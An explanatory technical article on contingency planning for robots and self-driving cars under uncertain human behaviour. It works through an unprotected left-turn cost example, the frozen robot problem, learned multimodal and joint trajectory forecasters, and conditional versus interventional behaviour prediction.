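# Contingency planning under uncertain human behaviour: planning for several possible futures with learned behaviour models

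## What is a contingency plan, and why is a single forecast not enough?

Contingency planning prepares a robot for several possible futures at once. A robot that moves among people, such as a car in traffic or an arm at a shared workbench, cannot predict with certainty what they will do next, and their actions often depend on its own. A contingency plan therefore has a separate continuation for each plausible human response, and its first actions are compatible with all of these continuations. The robot takes those first actions, observes how people respond, and follows the continuation that fits.

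The word "contingency" covers more than human behaviour. The review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any safety-relevant event whose form engineers know in advance but whose timing and likelihood they do not. Examples include a failing sensor, a sudden loss of grip, and a driver who may or may not cut in. The car can influence what people do, unlike a sensor fault or an icy road. A driver may brake, for example, because the car has begun to turn.

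### The unprotected left turn

A common example is the unprotected left turn, which *Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) uses to introduce a planner that learns its contingencies from data. Where traffic keeps to the right, a car turning left has to cross the path of oncoming vehicles. In this example, one oncoming vehicle has the right of way, and its driver may slow down to let the turning car through or may keep going.

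The turning car is the *robot*, which driving papers usually call the "ego" vehicle. A *behaviour model*, now usually a neural network trained on traffic recordings, takes the current scene and outputs a probability distribution over what the other driver will do. Its output for one situation is a *forecast*. "Yields" and "does not yield" are two *modes*, or qualitatively distinct futures. The planner's *horizon* is how far ahead it plans, which for a car in traffic is a few seconds.

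Few robots carry out their whole original plan, because events soon differ from any forecast. Under *model predictive control* (MPC), also called receding horizon control, the robot computes a plan up to the horizon, carries out the first step, takes new measurements and plans again from its current state.

In each round, the planner can compute either a fixed plan or a contingency plan. A *fixed plan* is a single sequence of actions that stays the same whatever others do, such as "Wait six seconds, then turn." A *contingency plan* is a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state of knowledge the robot might be in later, such as "Edge in; if the driver slows, turn, and otherwise stop." Zheng and colleagues write the rule as u_k = π(I_k), where u_k is the action the robot takes at step k and I_k is the information available at that step, including everything the robot has observed up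 to then.

Until the robot can tell a yielding driver from one who will keep going, its actions must be the same in both cases. A contingency plan for the left turn therefore has a shared first part, the *trunk*, followed by separate *branches*. Engineers often write it as a scenario tree.

A fixed plan is a contingency plan whose rule ignores the observations. The best contingency plan therefore never has a higher expected cost than the best fixed plan, as long as the behaviour model is right and the planner finds the optimum. How much lower the cost is depends on the situation, as a small example with made-up costs illustrates.

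### What the turn costs

Suppose the oncoming driver yields with probability 0.6, and the robot can see the driver's choice only after edging into the junction. Each outcome has a penalty that combines delay and danger. Waiting outside until the other car has passed has a penalty of 10. Turning regardless has a penalty of 3 if the driver yields and 100 if not, because the cars would then collide or nearly collide. Edging in first adds 1 to the penalty for a safe turn or a safe wait.

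| Plan | Driver yields (0.6) | Driver does not yield (0.4) | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait outside | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Turn regardless | 3 | 100 | 41.8 |
| Edge in, then turn regardless | 4 | 100 | 42.4 |
| Edge in, then wait regardless | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Edge in, then decide | 4 | 11 | 6.8 |
| Know the driver's choice in advance | 3 | 10 | 5.8 |

The first four rows are fixed plans, and waiting outside has the lowest mean of them. Edging in and then deciding is the contingency plan, with a mean of 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 11 = 6.8. The last row assumes knowledge the robot cannot have, so it is not a usable plan, but it gives a lower bound on the mean. Having to edge in to find out adds 1.0 to that bound, and considering only fixed plans adds a further 3.2.

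MPC does not close that gap in this example, even though the robot replans at every step, because the robot learns nothing new between steps. The planner compares 10, 11, 41.8 and 42.4 and picks the lowest, which is to wait. A moment later the oncoming car is nearer, but its driver has had nothing to respond to, so the probability is still 0.6 and the planner chooses to wait again. This repeats until the car has passed, and faster replanning would not change it. The planner rejects edging in because it must decide in advance what the robot will do afterwards, and both of the fixed endings are worse than waiting.

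Replanning does help when the information arrives regardless of what the robot does. If the driver slowed down without being prompted, a robot with a fixed plan would measure the change, plan again and turn. But its planner cannot choose an action because of what the robot would learn from it.

The best plan depends on p, the probability of yielding. Edging in and then deciding has an expected cost of 4p + 11(1 − p), or 11 − 7p, which is below 10 when p exceeds 1/7. Turning regardless has an expected cost of 100 − 97p, which is below 11 − 7p only when p exceeds 89/90, about 0.989. The contingency plan is therefore best when p is between 1/7 and 89/90.

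A planner limited to fixed plans switches from waiting to turning without checking at p = 90/97, about 0.93. It waits too readily below that point and turns too readily just above it. At p = 0.95 it turns, at a mean cost of 7.85, and one time in twenty it meets a driver who keeps going. Edging in would have a mean cost of 4.35 and avoid those encounters.

If the penalty for a collision rises from 100 to 1,000, the fixed planner becomes even more timid and waits until p reaches about 0.993. The threshold of 1/7 doesn't change, because the robot never pulls out in front of a driver who is not stopping, whether it waits outside or edges in and then decides. A higher collision penalty therefore widens the range of situations in which the fixed planner keeps the robot waiting outside the junction needlessly.

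The advantage of edging in depends on two assumptions. The first is that the robot interprets the driver's response correctly. If it mistook a non-yielding driver for a yielding one about 9 per cent of the time, the mean cost of edging in would rise to 10 and the advantage would disappear. The second is that the robot can still stop once it has edged in. Zheng and colleagues point out that some states lead to failure whatever the vehicle does next, so a fallback that begins only after the robot has entered such a state comes too late. A contingency planner works out the stopping branch before the robot moves, so it can rule out edging in too far to stop.

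### The frozen robot and the reckless one

Robots that move through crowds had already shown this kind of excessive caution. *Unfreezing the Robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) described the "freezing robot problem", which later papers often call the "frozen robot problem". Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

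A forecast of a pedestrian's position becomes less certain the further ahead it extends, and within a few seconds the possible positions of a dozen people may cover the whole floor. Several groups treated this uncertainty as the cause of the problem and tried to cap it or to forecast each person more precisely. Trautman and Krause argued that the cause lies elsewhere. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman's 2013 doctoral thesis, gives the argument in full.

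Even a planner that knows the exact future path of every pedestrian must steer the robot through whatever space those paths leave open. The floor area is fixed and each additional person takes up some of it, so the best remaining path gets worse without limit as the number of people grows. Uncertainty makes this worse because it spreads each person's possible positions over more of the floor. The problem can also occur with only a few people. If they walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, a planner with near-perfect forecasts sends it all the way round them, although they would have let it through.

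Such forecasts leave out the fact that people make room for each other, and for a robot. Trautman and Krause called this joint collision avoidance and built a statistical model in which the paths of the robot and the pedestrians adjust to one another. Trautman then tested it in a Caltech dining hall during peak hours, recording 488 runs with several planners. At densities near one person per square metre, his most developed version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner without cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. An over-cautious robot can be unsafe as well as slow, and in one run the robot hit the wall because it swerved so far to get out of people's way.

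Trautman attributes freezing to a forecast that ignores how people respond to the robot. The left-turn example shows a second cause. There, the forecast already allows for the driver's response to the robot edging in, but the fixed planner still waits because its plan ignores how the robot will respond to the driver. Fixing one of these problems does not fix the other. Trautman's own planner still computes a fixed path in each round, by picking the most probable combination of paths for everyone, including the robot. It relies on replanning if a pedestrian turns out not to give way. As the robot gets closer, the evidence outweighs the expectation of cooperation, and the robot steers around the pedestrian. There is usually time for that at walking pace, but there may not be in front of an oncoming car.

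A Google car had a similar problem on the road in a 2009 test, according to a New York Times account quoted by Lange in *Google's driverless cars follow all the traffic rules perfectly*. The car could not get through a four-way stop because it was waiting for the other drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. This is an anecdote, and it doesn't explain how the software chose its actions. Fortune (2015) reported that Google was by then designing its cars to drive more like people, which included creeping forward at stop signs to show other drivers which way the car will go. Chris Urmson, who led the project, had said that the prototypes were "a little more cautious than they need to be". Human drivers had run into the back of Google's cars in 12 of 16 minor accidents, and Fortune suggested over-cautious driving as a possible reason.

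The opposite mistake is to plan only for the most likely future. A planner that receives only the most probable mode, or discards the others, assumes that a driver who yields with probability 0.6 will certainly yield. It calculates a cost of 3 for the turn, when the true mean is 41.8. A planner makes a less obvious version of this mistake when it optimises the robot's path and the other driver's path together, as if it controlled both cars. The driver yields in the computed solution because that gives the robot the lowest cost. Rhinehart and colleagues call such planners overconfident. Trautman similarly warns that a robot that assumes everyone in a crowd will give way becomes obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

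Planning for the worst case instead of the most likely one brings back the problem of the frozen robot. Zheng and colleagues trace this through the history of robust control, where early methods looked for one sequence of actions that would work under every possible disturbance. Such sequences tend to be very conservative, and sometimes none exists, so the optimiser returns no plan. According to the review, this happens because the methods ignored the controller's ability to measure and adjust later. Safety analyses that guard against every possible human action can also freeze a robot, but they offer rigorous guarantees.

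### From classical planners to learned behaviour models

The idea of a contingency plan comes from artificial intelligence research. Pryor and Collins (1996), in *Planning for Contingencies*, give the example "try taking Western Avenue, but if it's blocked use Ashland". Classical planning programs could not produce such a plan because they were built on the assumptions that the planner knows the initial conditions completely, that every action has a predictable outcome, and that only the planner's own actions change the world. Under those assumptions, nothing is left to find out while carrying out the plan, so it needs no alternatives. WARPLAN-C was an early exception in 1976, but by Pryor and Collins's account, researchers more or less abandoned the subject until two new contingency planners, SENSP and CNLP, appeared in 1992.

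Pryor and Collins's own program, Cassandra, made the decision itself a step in the plan. In the example trip, the plan is to drive to Western Avenue, check the traffic, decide, and then take one road or the other. The decision step has a precondition, knowing whether the road is clear. Cassandra treats this precondition like any other goal and looks for actions that achieve it. Edging into a junction is also an information-gathering action of this kind. Pryor and Collins describe the approach as deferring a decision, because the planner can work out that a choice will be necessary, and what information the robot will need to make it, before the choice can be made.

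They also noticed that a plan that always works can still be a poor one. In one of their examples, Pat needs $50 to bet on a horse. She can ask Chris, who may refuse, or rob a convenience store, which is assumed to involve no uncertainty. It would be better to ask Chris first and rob the store only if Chris refuses. Cassandra could generate that plan, but choosing it over robbery alone would have required something like an expected-cost calculation, and Cassandra could not use probabilities. The fixed planner at the junction has the probabilities and does the calculation, but it has no "ask first" plan to evaluate.

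An extension of Cassandra could also construct what Pryor and Collins called fail-safe plans, for cases where the agent cannot find out which situation it is in. If one of two packages contains a bomb and nothing reveals which, the plan is to dunk both in water. This works only if the actions for one case do not interfere with those for the other, so it fails at a junction, where the robot cannot both turn and wait.

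Cassandra was too slow for practical use, and it did not handle events outside the planner's own actions, such as the movements of other drivers, so a road vehicle needed a different kind of planner. *Contingency Planning Over Probabilistic Obstacle Predictions for Autonomous Road Vehicles* (Hardy and Campbell, 2013) presented one that used smooth continuous paths instead of Cassandra's symbolic steps, and probabilistic forecasts of surrounding vehicles whose intentions were unknown. It optimised several contingency paths simultaneously and in real time, all with the same initial segment. This was feasible because the planner had a quick way to bound the probability of a collision, and because it clustered the possible motions of other vehicles, which let it handle more than one other vehicle.

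In simulation, Hardy and Campbell's planner drove more aggressively than one that planned a single path, without compromising overall safety. In the left-turn example, the drop from 10 to 6.8 also comes with no added collisions. However, the evidence comes only from simulation. The forecasts also did not depend on the robot's own future movements, so the planner could prepare for what other drivers might do but could not plan actions to prompt a response from them. Zheng and colleagues count this work among the early studies that established contingency planning within MPC for vehicles.

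By the late 2010s, some planners accounted for their influence on other drivers, but they used behaviour models that engineers had written by hand. Learned models that forecast plausible futures for several road users together came into use around 2019. Two examples are PRECOG and Multiple Futures Prediction, neither of which planned contingencies. PRECOG produced forecasts but did not control a vehicle, and the planning method in Multiple Futures Prediction chose a fixed sequence of actions. In 2021, LookOut combined learned forecasts with a plan that had a single fork, but it still did not model the robot's effect on others. In the same year, Contingencies from Observations combined a learned behaviour model with plans that take that effect into account.

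## How does a learned model describe several possible futures?

The left-turn example assumed a 0.6 probability of yielding. In a working system, this probability comes from the behaviour model's neural network, whose output can take several forms. The form matters because a contingency planner needs complete futures to branch on and a probability for each.

### From recordings to probabilities

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, describe a typical set of inputs at Waymo, the robotaxi company. The network receives each nearby road user's position, heading, speed and size over the past 5 seconds, the road layout as short line segments, and the recent states of the traffic lights. Other models start from raw laser scans and detect the road users from those. Waymo's network forecasts the next 11 seconds for eight road users at once, and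 was trained on 447,000 hours of human driving.

Each recording contains a scene S and the one future Y that followed it. Training by maximum likelihood adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log p(Y | S), which makes the recorded futures as probable as possible. No recording shows what else could have happened, but similar scenes end differently. Suppose drivers yielded in 60 per cent of the scenes that look alike to the network. If the network outputs a probability q for yielding, its average loss on these scenes is −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.6. A network that had to output one path with the smallest squared error would instead learn the average of the two futures, in which the driver partly slows down, even though perhaps no driver does that.

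### A weighted set of paths for each road user

The most common output is a short list of possible paths for each road user, with a probability for each path. Mathematically it is usually a Gaussian mixture:

p(y | S) = Σ_k p_k Π_t N(y_t; μ_k,t, C_k,t)

Here p_k is the probability of path k, μ_k,t is its predicted position at time t, and C_k,t describes the spread around that position.

Maximising this likelihood directly tends to make all the paths collapse onto nearly the same one, so many models use "winner-take-all" training, in which each recording corrects only the path that came closest to it. *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that this keeps the paths diverse but distorts their probabilities. For example, a network with 64 paths may split a 0.6 probability of turning right among a dozen near-copies with a probability of 0.05 each,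 so a single path for going straight with a probability of 0.1 ranks above each of them.

The effect was large when they tested Wayformer, a widely used forecaster, on the nuScenes driving dataset. They kept the five most probable of its 64 paths, and the closest of those five ended 8.3 metres from the true position on average. When they merged neighbouring paths into five clusters, the error fell to 3.1 metres. The network had predicted useful paths but ranked them badly, so a planner that keeps only the few most probable paths to save time could drop the one closest to what actually happens.

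### Two cars at a merge

Separate lists have a further problem when road users interact. Suppose cars A and B are about to merge into one lane ahead of the robot. Either A goes first and B gives way, with probability 0.6, or the reverse, with probability 0.4. A *marginal* forecast describes each car on its own, so it gives A a 0.6 probability of going first and B a 0.4 probability. Both probabilities are correct, but a planner that treats them as independent gets the following result.

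| Future | True probability | Marginal forecasts combined |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B gives way | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| B goes, A gives way | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Both go | 0 | 0.24 |
| Both give way | 0 | 0.24 |

Almost half of the probability now falls on futures that cannot happen. The robot may therefore brake for a collision between A and B, or prepare for a standstill. The number of combinations also grows exponentially with the number of road users. Eight road users with six possible paths each give about 1.7 million combinations.

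A *joint* forecast avoids both problems. Each mode describes one future for the whole scene, with one path per road user and one probability, so the merge needs only two modes.

It is less clear how often the pairing changes a robot's decision. In *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions*, Wang (2026) broke a joint forecaster's link between the robot's own predicted path and the traffic around it. Every individual path and probability was unchanged, so accuracy scores for individual road users stayed the same. The planner's choice changed in 3.0 per cent of cases in the main setting, and the new choices were neither clearly better nor clearly worse when judged against the recorded traffic. The experiment used small networks. It also kept the other cars' futures paired with one another, so it did not test the error in the merge example.

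### Step-by-step models and diffusion

An autoregressive model builds a joint future one time step at a time, much as a language model writes a sentence word by word. Waymo's model has this form:

p(A_1, …, A_T | S) = Π_t Π_m p(a_t^m | A_1, …, A_t−1, S)

The symbol a_t^m stands for the movement of road user m at step t, and A_t for everyone's movements at that step. Road users move independently within a step, but each movement depends on everyone's earlier movements. At the merge, A and B might both start to go in the same step, and they can then resolve the conflict in later steps.

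In *SMART*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) cut recorded trajectories into half-second pieces and clustered them into a fixed vocabulary of "motion tokens". Their network outputs a probability for every possible next token, draws one for each road user, and repeats. An eight-second future takes 16 rounds. Small errors build up over these rounds, so during training the researchers sometimes replaced the best-fitting token with a near neighbour, which taught the network to recover.

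SMART led the 2024 Waymo Sim Agents challenge, which scores how realistically simulated road users behave. Its version with 101 million parameters scored 0.761, and one with 7 million scored 0.759. Each step took under 10 milliseconds on average. These results are for simulation, and the team left forecasting and planning to future work.

Diffusion models also generate whole futures by sampling. They start from random noise and remove it over many small steps until plausible trajectories remain. Wong, Zou and You (2026), in *Encore*, place them after two older types of generative forecasters, generative adversarial networks and variational autoencoders. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Mode-as-Sequence* that diffusion covers the possible futures well but that the repeated denoising is too slow for use on board. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) still feeds diffusion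 samples to a planner. In its closed-loop tests, the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the robot did.

Sampled futures do not come with the probabilities of their modes, so a contingency planner has to estimate these by drawing many futures and counting. For example, it can estimate the probability that a driver yields by counting the samples in which the driver does so. If the true probability is 0.6, an estimate from 100 samples is typically off by about 0.05. A dangerous future with a probability of 1 per cent is missing from all 100 samples more than a third of the time.

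### Why a good accuracy score may not help a planner

Benchmarks usually score the best of K forecasts, with K = 6. The minimum final displacement error, or minFDE, is the distance between the road user's true final position and the closest predicted one. minADE instead averages the distance over the whole path. Taking the minimum makes sense when a recording shows only one future, because the other five forecasts may have been reasonable alternatives.

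But minFDE does not depend on the probabilities. Two forecasters that predict the same two paths at the left turn get the same score, even if one gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 0.99 and 0.01. With the costs used earlier, the second forecaster would make even a contingency planner turn without checking, at a true mean cost of 41.8 instead of 6.8. Some benchmarks add a penalty for giving the best path a low probability, but it adds at most 1 to an error measured in metres.

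The score also treats all errors of the same size alike. A two-metre error for a car driving away behind the robot counts as much as a two-metre error about whether a car will block the gap the robot is about to enter. The score ignores the five forecasts that were not closest, however absurd they are, but a planner that prepares for all six would have to brake for them.

Other measures reward different behaviour. The miss rate counts how often none of the K forecasts ends within a set tolerance of the true position. Soft mAP, the main measure for Waymo's dataset, also takes the ranking of the forecasts into account and gives no credit for a second forecast in the same place. *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* (Knoche, de Geus and Leibe, 2026) demonstrates the conflict between soft mAP and minFDE by selecting six paths in two different ways from the same network's predictions.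 Selecting for soft mAP gave a soft mAP of 0.50 and a minFDE of 1.33 metres. Selecting for minFDE reduced the error to 1.03 metres, but soft mAP fell to 0.16.

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected several forecasters to two planners in nuPlan, a benchmark that starts from recorded city traffic and scores driving in closed loop, where the robot's actions change what happens next. One planner used only the most probable forecast, and the other was a contingency planner. More accurate forecasts did not always lead to better driving, and some networks with up to 86 per cent fewer parameters did at least as well as the full versions. It also mattered whether forecasts were consistent from one moment to the next, which forecasting benchmarks do not measure because they evaluate only one forecast per scene. The other road users followed their recorded movements,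 so the tests could not show how forecasts perform when people respond to the robot.

By contrast, Baniodeh and colleagues at Waymo found that likelihood, accuracy and closed-loop driving improved together as they trained larger versions of one model on more data. The two results are compatible, because large gains within one family of models can lead to better driving even if differences of a few centimetres between rival designs do not. Bouzidi and colleagues note that the top 20 entries on Waymo's leaderboard were only 8 centimetres apart.

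### LookOut: futures that call for different reactions

Cui, Casas and colleagues (2021), at Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto, made an early attempt to train a forecaster for the planner's needs. Their paper, *LookOut*, started with a variational model that generated joint futures from random codes. This model needed too many samples to find rare futures, so they froze the part that turns codes into trajectories and trained a second network to jointly choose 15 codes whose futures covered more possibilities.

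The training objective for this second network had three main terms. The first was the distance between the recording and the closest of the 15 futures, as in a best-of-K score. The second rewarded differences between the robot's responses. The planner computed its best plan for each future, and the reward grew with the distance between the plans for each pair of futures. A future in which a distant car changes lane added nothing to this reward if the robot would drive the same way either way. The third term encouraged variety in everyone's movements, because in many scenes nobody affects the robot and the second term gives no signal. Freezing the trajectory generator prevented the network from increasing the second term's reward by making cars appear in front of the robot. A further network then assigned a probability to each of the 15 futures.

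The planner chose a one-second first action a, the trunk, to minimise

max_i c(a, Y_i) + Σ_i p(Y_i) min_b c(b, Y_i)

where c is the driving cost and b is a four-second branch that starts where a ends. The trunk had to be acceptable in the worst of the 15 futures, while each branch had to suit only its own future and counted in proportion to its probability. The planner solved this by brute force, with about 240 first actions and 260 continuations for each. The formula assumes that the robot will know after one second which future it is in.

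In closed-loop simulations of about 18 seconds, chosen to be difficult, LookOut collided in 7.9 per cent of runs and travelled 62.7 metres on average. The rival with the fewest collisions, which combined a simpler forecaster with a fixed-plan planner, collided in 8.5 per cent and travelled 55.9 metres. The published percentages fit a total of 164 runs, which would mean 13 collisions against 14, too small a difference to be meaningful.

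The comparison between planners is more informative. With LookOut's own forecasts, replacing the contingency planner with the fixed-plan one raised collisions from 13 runs to 21, or 12.8 per cent. With six other forecasters, switching from fixed plans to contingency plans reduced collisions for five and increased them for one, and the vehicle travelled further with all six. Across all seven forecasters, there were about 144 collisions with fixed plans and 116 with contingency plans. Removing the reward for different reactions while keeping the contingency planner raised collisions from 13 to about 18. This suggests that the reward helps, but a difference of five runs is weak evidence.

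### BeTop: who passes whom

LookOut distinguished futures by the robot's response. *Reasoning Multi-Agent Behavioral Topology for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead distinguished them by how road users' paths wind around each other. Its method, BeTop, borrows from braid theory, the mathematics of intertwined strands. It treats each road user's sideways position over time as a strand and checks which strands cross. At the merge, "A ahead of B" and "B ahead of A" are different braids, but a slightly faster or slower version of either belongs to the same braid, so a continuous range of trajectories reduces to a few arrangements.

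The network learns to predict whether the future paths of each pair of road users intertwine, which is a simpler label than the full braid. It uses these predictions to select the road users that need attention and builds joint futures only from those, which avoids most of the 1.7 million combinations. Its training also includes a contingency cost much like LookOut's, with a cautious short-term plan followed by branches for the different joint futures.

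On a general set of nuPlan scenarios, BeTop's planner scored 90.2 out of 100 when other traffic replayed its recorded motion and 85.7 when simulated drivers reacted to the robot. PDM-Closed, a planner built from hand-written rules, scored 90.1 and 91.6. On harder scenarios, BeTop scored 77.1 to PDM-Closed's 65.1 with replayed traffic, but 68.8 to its 75.2 with reactive traffic. The learned planner therefore did worse than the rule-based one in both tests with reactive traffic, although the simulated drivers in those tests also follow a simple rule. Removing the branched plan lowered BeTop's general scores to 89.4 with replayed traffic and 83.0 with reactive traffic, so the branches helped more when traffic reacted.

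On Waymo's joint prediction benchmark, BeTop ranked possible futures better than MTR++, a strong earlier model, with a soft mAP of 0.247 against 0.237, the best at the time. Its predicted positions were less accurate, with a minFDE of 2.27 metres against 1.95.

### The strongest recent forecasters

Zhou and colleagues' Parallel ModeSeq won Waymo's 2025 challenge for joint forecasts. Most forecasters produce their candidate futures independently, which makes duplicates more likely. Parallel ModeSeq orders the candidates and makes each one depend on those before it, so that later candidates can cover futures that are still missing. Unlike winner-take-all training, its training credits the earliest candidate that comes close enough to the recording, even if a later one is closer. In tests on individual road users, this change improved the candidates' ranking but made their final positions about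 4 centimetres less accurate.

The model's minFDE was 1.69 metres, compared with 2.28 for a BeTop entry that combined several networks, and its soft mAP was also better, at 0.298 against 0.257. Even so, its miss rate was 38 per cent, which means that in 38 per cent of these interactive cases none of the six joint futures was close enough to what happened. A planner that branched on those six futures would have had no branch for the real one.

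Knoche and colleagues obtained the best results for individual road users on Waymo's benchmark by maximising the full likelihood instead of using winner-take-all. Wu, Luo and colleagues warn that this approach often collapses. The most successful version fits a separate mixture at each time step. This gives better probabilities for where a car will be, but it weakens the link between one time step and the next, which is a drawback for a contingency planner because it needs whole futures. Knoche and colleagues also saw signs of overfitting on a second dataset, Argoverse 2. *MoCAR* (2026) matched the leading models on that dataset with a step-by-step design, without the separate refinement stage that other models use to correct their first forecasts.

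## Should the forecast of other people depend on what the robot does?

Many forecasters produce one set of futures for a scene, whatever the robot intends to do. A planner that uses such a forecast cannot account for a driver who will slow down only if the robot edges into the junction. The alternative is to forecast what others will do under each candidate plan. These forecasts also come from recordings, in which drivers' actions are correlated for many reasons besides their influence on one another.

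### Who responds to whom

Rhinehart and colleagues distinguish four structures that a planner can assume.

- **Robot leader.** The robot fixes its whole trajectory and the others respond to it. The planner can foresee that edging in may make a driver slow down, but the robot's later actions do not depend on whether the driver does.
- **Human leader.** The planner forecasts the others first and the robot then responds to them. Its later actions can differ between futures, but the probabilities of those futures are the same whether it edges in or stays outside.
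- **Joint choice.** The planner chooses everyone's trajectory, as if it controlled all the vehicles.
- **Co-leader.** The robot and the others respond to each other at every step.

These assumptions affect the decision in the left-turn example. The 0.6 probability of yielding applied when the robot edges in. Suppose that no oncoming driver slows down for a car that waits outside, and that recorded drivers in the robot's position edge in one time in five. A forecast that ignores the robot's plan then gives a probability of yielding of 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Under this forecast, the expected cost of edging in and then deciding is 11 − 7 × 0.12 = 10.16, slightly more than the 10 for waiting.

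| Structure | Choice at the junction | Cost the planner expects | True mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot leader | Wait outside | 10 | 10 |
| Human leader | Wait outside | 10 | 10 |
| Joint choice | Turn regardless | 3 | 41.8 |
| Co-leader | Edge in, then decide | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The robot-leader and human-leader planners are both underconfident here, for different reasons. The robot-leader planner, which is the fixed planner from the earlier example, has the right probability but cannot plan to wait and see. The human-leader planner can do this, but its probability is too low because it ignores the effect of edging in. Rhinehart and colleagues' underconfident baseline had both faults, and in their simulated left turns it always let the oncoming car pass first. The joint-choice planner makes the overconfident mistake described earlier by assuming the other driver will yield.

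Rhinehart and colleagues call human-leader planning *passive contingency*. A passive planner prepares the robot to react to others but ignores the robot's influence on them. Hardy and Campbell's planner and LookOut are passive. Co-leader planning is *active contingency*, which models influence in both directions. Of the two, only an active planner can choose to edge in or switch on an indicator because of how others may respond. A robot-leader planner is neither passive nor active, because its plan has no branches.

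### Conditional behaviour prediction

An active planner needs a behaviour model that takes the robot's plan as an input. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) trained such a model at Waymo. It predicts what another agent will do if the robot takes a given action.

The network receives the usual description of the scene, including lanes, traffic lights and recent movements, and a *query*, the complete future trajectory of one road user, A. For up to 20 nearby vehicles, it outputs a Gaussian mixture over 287 possible paths covering the next 15 seconds. It produces each path in one pass rather than step by step.

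The training data came from 19 million scenes. In each one, the researchers picked a vehicle at random to be A and used its recorded future as the query. They left the query blank in 5 per cent of the samples, so that the same network could also produce ordinary forecasts.

The difference between the two kinds of forecast gives a measure of how strongly two road users interact. For one plan s_A, Tolstaya and colleagues calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between B's forecast with the query and B's forecast without it. They then average over A's possible plans:

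I(S_A, S_B) = Σ p(s_A) · KL( p(S_B | s_A) ‖ p(S_B) )

This average is the *mutual information* between the two futures. It is zero if knowing A's future doesn't help predict B's, and high if one car closely follows another.

Across more than 8 million pairs of vehicles, the query reduced the probability-weighted average error of the six most probable paths by 10 per cent, from 3.49 to 3.14 metres. The error of the closest of the six fell by only 3 per cent, so the query seems to have helped mainly by improving the probabilities the network gave to paths it could already predict. On Argoverse, a public dataset, the error of the closest path fell by 0.8 per cent.

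The interactivity score also helped identify the vehicles that matter to the robot. In one test, the researchers kept only some of the vehicles in each scene and forecast the autonomous car's path. When they kept up to four vehicles, choosing them by the score gave better forecasts than choosing the nearest ones. With more than four, choosing by distance worked better.

Some high-scoring pairs did not influence each other. In one example, two cars slowed down side by side because a traffic light had changed. Tolstaya and colleagues acknowledge that their model cannot distinguish correlation from causation in such cases. The score is also the same in both directions, so it cannot show which of two drivers is responding to the other. The researchers suggest checking how probable a plan is before using it as a query, because the model may be unreliable for plans that drivers rarely follow.

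### When the robot's plan counts as evidence

*Interventional Behavior Prediction* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2022) raises the more basic objection that a conditional forecast treats the robot's plan as an observation, and therefore as evidence about the other driver. But the robot chooses its plan, and that choice reveals nothing about the other driver's intentions.

Suppose that half of oncoming drivers yield. In the recordings, the turning driver enters the junction in 80 per cent of cases when the other driver is yielding, and in 10 per cent when not. Among the cases in which the turning driver entered, the other was yielding with probability

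P(yielding | entered) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.4 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89.

This accurately describes the recordings. But the turning drivers usually entered because they could see the other car giving way, and a robot that enters regardless has no such reason. If entering does not change what the other driver does, the probability of yielding is still 50 per cent. In the notation of causal inference, P(yielding | do(enter)) = 0.5, where "do" means that the robot enters whether or not the usual reasons for entering are present. This is called an *interventional forecast*.

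With the costs used earlier, turning regardless appears to cost 100 − 97 × 0.89, or about 14, under the conditional forecast, but its true cost is 51.5. The error is larger if the recorded drivers were more careful. If they entered in only 1 per cent of cases when the other driver was not yielding, the conditional probability of yielding would rise to 98.8 per cent. Turning regardless would then appear to cost 4.2, less than waiting, although its true cost would still be 51.5.

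The interactivity score has the same weakness. In the original example, the mutual information between entering and yielding is about 0.4 bits, out of 1 bit of total uncertainty about yielding. The score is substantial even though entering does not influence the other driver.

Real drivers often respond to a car that enters. A conditional forecast therefore mixes this response with the misleading evidence, and its accuracy on recordings does not show how much of the forecast comes from each.

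Tang and colleagues demonstrated the problem with two simulated cars, each 15 metres from the point where their paths crossed. The human's car was travelling at 8 metres per second and the robot's at 5. Normally, a standard car-following rule with random variation controlled both cars, and the one due to arrive first had the right of way. The robot instead accelerated hard to 10 metres per second. Under the normal rule, a car would probably accelerate like this only if the other was giving way, so in the conditional forecast the human always yielded and the cars never collided. When the researchers simulated the robot's acceleration, the human sometimes failed to yield or braked much later than forecast.

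### Training and testing an interventional forecast

In the simulation, the researchers could run the robot's plan and see what happened. Recordings do not allow this, so they used the rule that, in any interventional forecast, what another driver does now cannot depend on what the robot will do later. A conditional forecast can break this rule, because in effect it describes drivers who know the robot's plan in advance.

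Tang and colleagues applied the rule to Trajectron++, a forecaster that can take the robot's plan as an input. One part of the network processes the plan a step at a time as it generates the other driver's path, which respects the order of events. But another part first uses a summary of the whole plan to select the general type of future, so the robot's planned actions five seconds from now can affect the forecast for the next second. The researchers blocked this summary and trained the network on the same recordings as before.

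They also proposed a test for such leaks. It divides a six-second plan into three equal segments and measures how much each one improves the forecast for the first two seconds. The last two segments should contribute nothing. The measure is a Shapley value, which averages the improvement from adding a segment over all combinations of the other segments.

On the nuScenes dataset, the first segment of the plan reduced the original network's average error in position after two seconds by 3.3 centimetres. The two later segments together reduced it by another 2.3 centimetres, so about 40 per cent of the benefit came from actions the robot had not yet taken. After the change, the later segments changed the error by no more than 0.01 centimetres.

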